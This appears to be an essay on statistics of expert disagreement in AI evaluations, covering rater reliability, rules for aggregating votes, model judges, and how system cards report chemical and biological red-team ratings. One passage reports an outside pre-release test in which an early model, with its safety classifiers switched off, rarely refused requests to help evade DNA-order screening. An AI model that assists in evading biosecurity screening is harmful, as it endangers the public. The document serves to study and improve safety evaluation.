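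Borgohain and Mariathas treat the unexplained part as pattern and occasion noise, but it must also include real differences in quality between replies, because their model has no separate term for the case. We can roughly separate the two. Pairs of physicians judging the same case disagreed 22% of the time. For yes-or-no verdicts, the variance within a case is half the disagreement rate, or 0.11. The total variance is 0.18, so disagreement makes up about 61% of it. A little under 60 of the 81.8 points are therefore unexplained disagreement, and the rest are differences between replies that both physicians could see.

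The data can't show what caused that disagreement. Most cases (94.1%) had exactly two physician graders, and no physician graded the same case twice, so a split could come from a slip, a different reading of the criterion or a different standard. Slips and changes of mind could explain a large part of the disagreement. In a breast biopsy study that the paper cites, pathologists who reread slides they had diagnosed as atypia, a borderline finding, agreed with their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

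The analysis found one cause of disagreement that evaluators can act on. Other physicians had already labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty involved.

| Conversation | Cases with split verdicts |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of disagreement among physicians by 2.55, while genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. Physicians can be unsure what is wrong with a patient and still agree that a reply handles the uncertainty well. But if a question about a baby leaves out the baby's age, they may assume different ages when they judge the reply.

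These labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and part of the effect may come from the criteria. Criteria about whether a reply asked for missing information had the highest disagreement rate of any group (30%), and they probably apply most often when information is missing. Some conversations test whether the model will ask for missing information, so evaluators shouldn't fill every gap. In those cases, they can tell graders what is missing and whether a good reply has to ask for it.

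### A dependable average from people who disagree

A panel's average can be reliable even when its members barely agree. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average of k raters from r, the reliability of one:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For the three translators, this gives 3 × 0.75 / (1 + 2 × 0.75) = 0.9. With much weaker raters, whose individual reliability is only 0.2, a larger panel still does well:

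| Raters | Reliability of their average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.83 |

*TasteBench* (Thomas, Patnaik and colleagues, 2026) provides an extreme example. Untrained consumers rated how closely 215 plant-based foods resembled the meat or dairy products they imitate. Individual tasters hardly agreed, with an alpha of 0.077. But each product had at least 100 ratings, and the panel's rankings had a split-half reliability of 0.825, a measure of how well results from two halves of a panel match. Given the alpha, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts a reliability of about 0.81 for 50 tasters and 0.89 for 100. The observed reliability is close to these predictions, although alpha and split-half reliability aren't strictly comparable.

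When two products differed in the panel's average, the median taster ranked them the same way as the rest of the panel 65% of the time, and the best model did so 66% of the time. The model therefore did about as well as a typical taster, but a typical taster is a poor predictor of the panel's ranking. The study had no expert tasters, so it doesn't show how much training would help tasters.

Spearman-Brown assumes that the raters are interchangeable and make independent errors. Averaging can't remove a bias they all share, and a discussion beforehand can make their errors similar. An average can also hide a division among raters. Suppose 60% of translators like literal versions and give page A a 9 and page B a 3, while the other 40% give the reverse scores. The averages are 6.6 and 5.4, though nobody gave either page a score near 6. Another large panel with the same mix would produce almost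 the same averages.

### Looking for schools

Researchers can look for such divisions by checking whether some raters consistently agree more with each other than with everyone else. In *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, Torgerson and Green (1950) correlated the grades that 20 readers gave to 38 essays. The readers mostly shared one standard. The researchers also found weak signs of three schools of thought, but said these could be due to chance. In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, Diederich, French and Carlton (1961) studied many more judges and found much less agreement. More than half the variation in grades came from random error or readers' personal preferences.

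*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) suggests having annotators judge each other's answers and reasons. If everyone struggles with the same items, those items are probably ambiguous. If two annotators keep accepting each other's reasoning when others don't, those two may share a standard.

In one dataset, four annotators decided whether one sentence followed from another and wrote down why. Two months later, the same annotators reviewed all the answers and explanations without knowing who had written them. According to the fitted model, a typical annotator had about a 7% chance of rejecting their own earlier answer, though with only four people the plausible range is 2% to 21%. An annotator who rejects their own answer probably made a mistake the first time, while one who disagrees with colleagues and stands by their answer after two months probably reads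 the sentences differently. Experts with a tacit skill may have no explanation to review, but they can still judge the same work again.

### Why human agreement is not a ceiling

A model can agree with people more than people agree with each other, because two people can both make mistakes and the model may make fewer. Researchers often assume that this is impossible. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016), for example, had that assumption as its main hypothesis.

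Suppose experts in a field share a preference between two pieces of work, but each expert's choice matches it only with probability q. If their mistakes are independent, two experts agree when both match the shared preference or both miss it:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

Solving for q gives

q = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

GDPval's experts agreed 71% of the time, so q, the probability that an expert chooses the shared preference, is (1 + √0.42) / 2, or about 82%. A model that always chose the shared preference would agree with an individual expert 82% of the time, 11 percentage points more than the experts agree with each other. By the same reasoning, GDPval's automated grader, which agreed with experts 66% of the time, matches the shared preference about 75% of the time.

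This calculation assumes that there are only two options, that the experts are equally reliable and, least realistically, that all comparisons are equally hard. Suppose instead that experts always agree on 42% of comparisons and toss a coin on the other 58%. They would still agree 71% of the time (0.42 + 0.29), but no model could predict an individual expert's choice more than 71% of the time. If difficulty varies less sharply than this, the ceiling is between 71% and 82%.

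Experts' mistakes may not be independent. If they all favour longer answers, as the lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study seemed to, they will agree more often than their skill alone would explain. A model that copies the bias will appear better than one that judges the work correctly. If the field is divided into schools, its experts may share no preference for a model to match.

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, used simulations to test whether a model can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other. Two artificial annotators labelled examples with a lot of random error, and a simple model learned from 1,000 of their labels. The model's kappa with the annotators was about 0.35, compared with 0.16 between the annotators, because the random errors had mostly cancelled out in training. The model's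 kappa could still be higher when one annotator was stricter than the other, but it was lower when the model lacked information that mattered a lot to the annotators. A model given only the notes has this problem if the nurse's judgment depends on how the baby looks. The paper also cites a review that found 20 real systems that agreed with people more than people agreed with each other.

### Settling disagreements or keeping them

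Disagreement is usually resolved by *adjudication*, in which the experts discuss the case or a senior colleague decides. This makes sense when the disagreement comes from slips, unclear instructions or missing information. Keeping a misreading in the answer key would give a model credit for repeating it. Some decisions also need a single answer, such as which of two drugs to give a patient.

The computer scientists Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued in 2015 against assuming that every item has one true label. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) summarises their view that disagreement often reflects ambiguity rather than error. It also cites a study of sentence pairs like those in Chew and colleagues' work, in which disagreement persisted as researchers collected more ratings. If random slips had caused the disagreement, a clear majority should have emerged. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*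 (2025) cites an analysis of two human preference datasets used to train language models. People disagreed on over 30% of the examples, and pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those disagreements.

Valerio Basile and colleagues argued in 2021 that evaluations should take disagreement into account instead of relying on one correct label. One way is to compare the model's probabilities with how the experts voted. Suppose six out of ten physicians pass a reply. One model gives a 55% chance that a physician would pass it, and another gives 95%. Both are right according to the majority. A measure called the Manhattan distance adds up the differences for each possible verdict:

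first model: |0.55 − 0.60| + |0.45 − 0.40| = 0.10

second model: |0.95 − 0.60| + |0.05 − 0.40| = 0.70

The second model does much worse because it is nearly certain about a reply on which the physicians are divided.

Keeping each grader's vote is only useful if there are enough graders. When two physicians split, the recorded distribution is 50–50, whether physicians in general are evenly divided or 95% of them would pass the reply. Most HealthBench cases have too few graders to tell these situations apart.

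If a senior translator adjudicates every dispute, the answer key reflects her taste but appears to reflect the profession's.

Borgohain and Mariathas draw on earlier work on medical adjudication to distinguish disagreements that discussion resolves from those it doesn't. Evaluators can use this distinction to decide which disagreements to keep. They can collect independent verdicts, then return the disputed cases with any missing information and a clearer criterion, and ask each expert to judge again without pressing them to agree. If a physician realises that she missed a line, her new verdict should replace the old one in the answer key. If two physicians have read the same facts and still disagree, the key should keep both verdicts.

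## Reporting expert disagreement in frontier evaluations

When an answer key keeps every expert's verdict, evaluators need a rule for combining the verdicts into a score, and different rules can give very different scores. The choice of rule matters most in a *frontier evaluation*, a test of a leading AI model whose result informs decisions about the model's release or safeguards.

### One set of votes, four scores

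Suppose three physicians each pass or fail the same 100 replies from a health chatbot. All three pass 50 replies, two of the three pass another 20, only one passes another 15, and nobody passes the last 15.

| Rule for counting a pass | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All three physicians pass the reply | 50 / 100 | 50% |
| Mean vote | (150 + 40 + 15) / 300 | 68.3% |
| Majority | (50 + 20) / 100 | 70% |
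| At least one physician passes it | (50 + 20 + 15) / 100 | 85% |

With 100 replies, the majority score has a margin of error of about 9 points. Changing the rule can move the score by 35.

If a developer claims that physicians would accept most of the chatbot's replies, the majority or mean vote is a fair measure, because one physician's mistake shouldn't decide the result. If the claim is that the replies are safe, requiring unanimity is better, because the one physician who objects may have seen a danger the other two missed. In a weapons test, a "pass" usually means the model gave an attacker useful help. A cautious evaluator would therefore count every reply that at least one expert passed, and report 85%.

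The right rule depends on what each kind of mistake costs. If p is the chance that a reply is dangerous, treating it as dangerous makes sense when

p × cost of a missed danger > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose one of three experts calls a reply dangerous, and we take the probability that it is dangerous to be 1/3. Flagging it is worthwhile if missing a danger is more than twice as bad as raising a false alarm. If only one of ten experts objects, and we take the probability to be 1/10, missing a danger would have to be more than nine times as bad. It probably is that much worse when the advice concerns a suicidal teenager or a dangerous virus.

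A score based on unanimity also depends on the number of graders. If each physician independently fails 5% of good replies by mistake, three physicians will all pass a good reply 86% of the time, but ten will do so only 60% of the time. A developer who reports such a score has to say how many people graded each reply.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI report expert judgments

Developers publish safety results in a *system card*, a document that accompanies a new model. For its September 2026 card on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had to decide whether the model could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. Experts in fields such as virology and chemical defence developed attack scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. A 3 means help comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 means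 rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's.

Two chemistry experts gave the model a 3, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist. A third gave it a 0, meaning it offered nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search. Anthropic describes this split in the text and plots each expert's rating as a separate dot. That is good practice because the average is 2, a score that none of the chemists gave.

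Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross the threshold, citing weaknesses such as poor strategic judgment and a lack of new ideas. The experts' disagreement did not affect this conclusion because no expert gave a 4. If the threshold had been 3, the median rating would have reached it but the average would not, so Anthropic would have needed to choose in advance how to combine the ratings.

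The 0 is harder to interpret because Anthropic doesn't give the chemist's reasons. The experts rated scenarios they had developed with the model, so the chemists may not have been judging the same work. The one who gave 0 may have chosen a harder scenario or asked less useful questions. Or that chemist may have noticed mistakes that the other two missed, in which case the other two ratings were too high. Anthropic did find that people who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors.

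The card also describes an exercise in which five biologists, each working with a language-model specialist, planned how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Independent experts graded the plans and could not reliably tell the plant-disease specialists' work from the generalists'. Anthropic concludes that the model largely made up for the generalists' lack of expertise. But unreliable grading could also explain the result, and the card does not report how well the graders agreed with one another.

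*Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment, agrees that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of the threshold. It mainly objects that the decision relies heavily on subjective ratings from possibly fewer than ten experts, and that Anthropic disclosed no independent check. The reviewers had to guess the size of the panel, which the card could have stated in one sentence. Anthropic has been open about its own doubts, though. In its June 2026 card for Mythos 5, it called the corresponding decision "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models.

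OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists the evaluations that determine a model's risk level separately from those that are only informative, so readers can see which results counted. Turner quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, a newer test in which the model predicts whether experiments will support a hypothesis. The test compares these predictions with 21 unpublished laboratory results from seven academics, so scoring doesn't depend on expert votes.

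OpenAI also let outsiders test GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio received access on October 26 and sent preliminary findings four days later. With the separate safety classifiers switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests to help evade DNA-order screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request. SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, and OpenAI released the model on November 17. Readers can therefore see what changed because of the outside experts' findings and how little time there was to consider the final report.

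### What reporting standards ask for

The most detailed standard for reporting these tests comes from McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. It has 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities, and several of them concern expert judgment:

- **Graders:** their qualifications and affiliations, how many there were, and how the evaluators recruited them.
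- **Grading:** the instructions, whether graders knew who or what had written an answer, how many people graded each item, and how evaluators settled disagreements.
- **Agreement:** a statistic such as Cohen's kappa.
- **Model judges:** whether anyone compared the judge's grades with those of experts or another judge, and how well they agreed.
- **Interpretation:** any notable disagreement about what the results mean.

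McCaslin and colleagues warn that majority voting can suppress legitimate dissent, but STREAM doesn't call for reporting the individual votes or the score under a different rule. In one of its model answers, graders discuss their disagreements and exclude the 7% of responses on which they can't reach consensus. Excluding contested items can inflate a model's score. Dropping the 35 replies on which the three physicians disagreed raises the chatbot's score above its majority score, to 50 out of 65, or 77%.

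The first version of STREAM also covers only benchmarks, though it offers some preliminary guidance on uplift studies. It does not cover expert red teaming, which produced Anthropic's split ratings, so the standard is weakest where developers rely most on expert opinion.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the STREAM standard to reports on three models from spring 2025. For any one test, Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro at least partly met no more than 5 of 19 applicable criteria, and Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 no more than 11 of 23. OpenAI's report on o3 met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another. These reports predate the standard, so they are a baseline, not a guide to current practice. None of the three stated what evidence would have overturned its conclusions.

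Of the three developers, only Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for a virology test, but it left out the scores of human experts. Its chart of six tests showed only that the model had beaten earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores to the chart, the model was ahead of the experts on three tests and plausibly level with them on the other three.

Human scores need careful reporting too. McCaslin and colleagues base much of their advice on a 2025 checklist for human baselines by Wei and colleagues. A developer should say how many people took the test, what kind of experts they were, how long they had, what tools they could use and what they earned for doing well. It should also disclose any differences between the test they took and the one the model took. Poorly motivated experts set a low baseline, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is.

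Anthropic compared Mythos 5.1 with 57 people on a task that involved designing RNA sequences. The people had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and a limit of a million tokens (word fragments). Outside reviewers estimate that the people had two to ten times the model's resources, so the test may understate what the model can do.

An average baseline also hides how much the experts differ. Suppose five virologists score 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 55%, for an average of 25%. A model that scores 30% beats the average and four of the five virologists, but is far behind the best. The best score matters more than the average when judging whether a model can replace a world-leading specialist.

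### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Qualified experts can disagree badly about mental-health safety. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 replies from four language models to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and addiction. They trained together for 90 minutes, then separately scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, without knowing which model had written it.

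The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, the calculation that gave 0.63 for the three translators' pass-or-fail scores. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 for a single psychiatrist, and even for the average of all three psychiatrists it was between 0.22 and 0.56.

Agreement was worst on "boundaries", meaning how clearly a reply acknowledged the limits of an AI. One psychiatrist, Expert C, gave 92% of the replies a 2 out of 5. Expert A gave 170 replies a 4, and C gave 163 of those a 2. In interviews afterwards, C explained that a reply deserved a high score only if it reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

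Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects different clinical philosophies, and that more training or discussion would not resolve it. C's explanation fits C's scores well. But the rubric probably made the disagreement worse by combining in one score whether a reply mentions being an AI and whether it suggests professional help. If the raters had answered these as separate questions, A and C might have agreed on both answers. They would still have disagreed about whether the reminder is necessary, but readers could have seen exactly what the dispute was about.

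Some of the study's stronger claims need care. Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.203, which the researchers interpret as one psychiatrist scoring replies high when others scored them low. But a constant difference in strictness can also push alpha below zero, and C's scores hardly varied. Each psychiatrist rated each reply only once, so the study can't show how consistent each psychiatrist's own ratings were. The paper also describes the harm scores inconsistently, first with 5 as the best score and later with higher scores meaning more harm. C gave the highest harm scores, so it is unclear whether C considered the replies more or less dangerous than the others did.

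The experts disagreed more on some of the most serious topics. On average, scores differed from the panel's mean by 0.60 points for replies about hallucinations or suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 for replies about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The gap is modest, but it means a panel's average is less reliable on topics where mistakes could be fatal.

Experts in other studies have also disagreed. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), the most common type of disagreement, accounting for 27.5% of 229 cases, was between one clinician who rated a chatbot's behaviour as best practice and another who saw high potential for harm. After two training sessions, the clinicians in *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of chatbots' conversations with adolescents, still found it hard to agree on how to balance different approaches to safety.

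### Checking a model judge when experts disagree

Guerdan and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, studied how to check a language-model judge when an item can have more than one correct rating. They found that how evaluators collect ratings, combine them and measure agreement affects which judge they select and what they conclude about the model they are testing.

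For example, suppose that of the 100 chatbot replies, a lenient judge passes the 70 that a majority of physicians passed, and a strict judge passes only the 50 that all three passed.

| What the judge has to match | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| The majority verdict | 100% | 80% |
| The unanimity rule | 80% | 100% |
| Each physician's individual votes | 88% | 82% |
| Any verdict that at least one physician gave | 100% | 100% |

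The lenient judge ranks higher if evaluators use the majority verdict, and the strict one ranks higher if they require unanimity. If they accept any physician's verdict, the judges tie, even though one gives a score of 70% and the other 50%.

Evaluators should therefore choose the rule that suits the decision before they compare judges, and report the most serious mistakes separately. If one physician's objection is enough to make a reply unsafe, 50 of the 100 replies are unsafe. Under this rule, the lenient judge has 80% agreement but passes 20 of the 50 unsafe replies, or 40%.

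A physician who thinks a reply is borderline still has to choose pass or fail, so a split vote may mean that two physicians firmly disagree or that neither has a strong view. Evaluators can distinguish these cases by letting graders mark every verdict they consider defensible. If all three physicians mark both verdicts, the judge shouldn't lose credit for choosing either. If two mark only pass and the third marks only fail, the physicians disagree, and the evaluators need a rule to settle it.

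Agreeing with experts more than they agree with one another is not enough to validate a judge. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), a model judge's ratings of concerning chatbot behaviour correlated with an individual clinician's at 0.49, while two clinicians' ratings correlated at 0.41. If the clinicians share one opinion and make independent errors, each clinician's ratings correlate with that opinion at √0.41, or about 0.64, and the judge's ratings correlate with it at 0.49 / 0.64, or about 0.77. That is fairly good, but it assumes a shared opinion, which Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists didn't seem to have.

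### A reporting template

A developer can report most of what readers need in a short table. This one uses the 100 chatbot replies, with invented details about the physicians and the decision.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Expert selection | Three emergency physicians with 6 to 20 years' experience, chosen from 12 applicants by a trial on cases with known outcomes. None works for the developer. |
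| Raw votes | 50 replies with three passes, 20 with two, 15 with one and 15 with none. A file gives each physician's vote on each reply under a code name. |
| Agreement | Kappa for three graders: 0.46 (95% interval 0.32 to 0.60). |
| Result under each rule | Unanimity 50%, mean vote 68.3%, majority 70%, at least one pass 85%. |
| Reasons for dissent | In 20 of the 35 split cases, the parent hadn't given the baby's age. In 15, one physician wanted every feverish baby to go to hospital. |
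| Effect on the decision | The developer had required 60% under the unanimity rule before testing began. The chatbot failed and will not give advice about babies. It would have qualified under the majority rule. |

The kappa interval shows how much the result might change with a different set of replies, but not with different physicians. The biology and chemistry intervals in Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) combine uncertainty from the limited number of questions and from variation in the model's answers. In a test with expert graders, such an interval would leave out the uncertainty from the choice of experts. Three physicians are too few to estimate that uncertainty well, so the developer should say so or recruit a second panel for some of the replies.

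If physicians change their votes after a discussion, the file should include both the original and final votes. In red teaming, it should also identify the scenario each expert worked on. Having two chemists rate the same conversation with the model would show whether they disagree about the model or just tried different things.

### Cost, privacy, hazards and false doubt

The extra reporting takes little work once the experts have voted. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for their own criteria and found that many needed only a few sentences. The main expense is the experts' time. A developer who can't afford three graders for every reply can use three on a random sample and one on the rest, then report agreement for the sample.

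Privacy is a bigger problem in small fields, where colleagues might recognise one of three chemical-weapons specialists from a job history. STREAM lets developers leave out details that would identify a grader. Code names and broad descriptions help, but they make it harder for outsiders to judge whether a grader had the right expertise. An independent body could check the experts' credentials in private.

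Experts' reasons for dissent can be dangerous to publish if they explain which step of a weapons plan the model got wrong. STREAM proposes that developers give sensitive details to an independent party, such as a government AI security institute, and publish a statement from it. The experts' votes seldom reveal anything hazardous, so a developer can usually publish them even when it has to withhold the reasons.

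Publishing dissent can also create false doubt. A careless reader might take one objection as proof that a well-supported finding is disputed, and a company could quote the chemist's 0 to suggest that its model is harmless. Developers can reduce this risk by stating whether their decision would change if the dissenting expert were right. For Mythos 5.1, the 0 would not have changed the decision, because the model was already below the threshold. A single 4 would have deserved far more attention, even if every other expert had given a 2.
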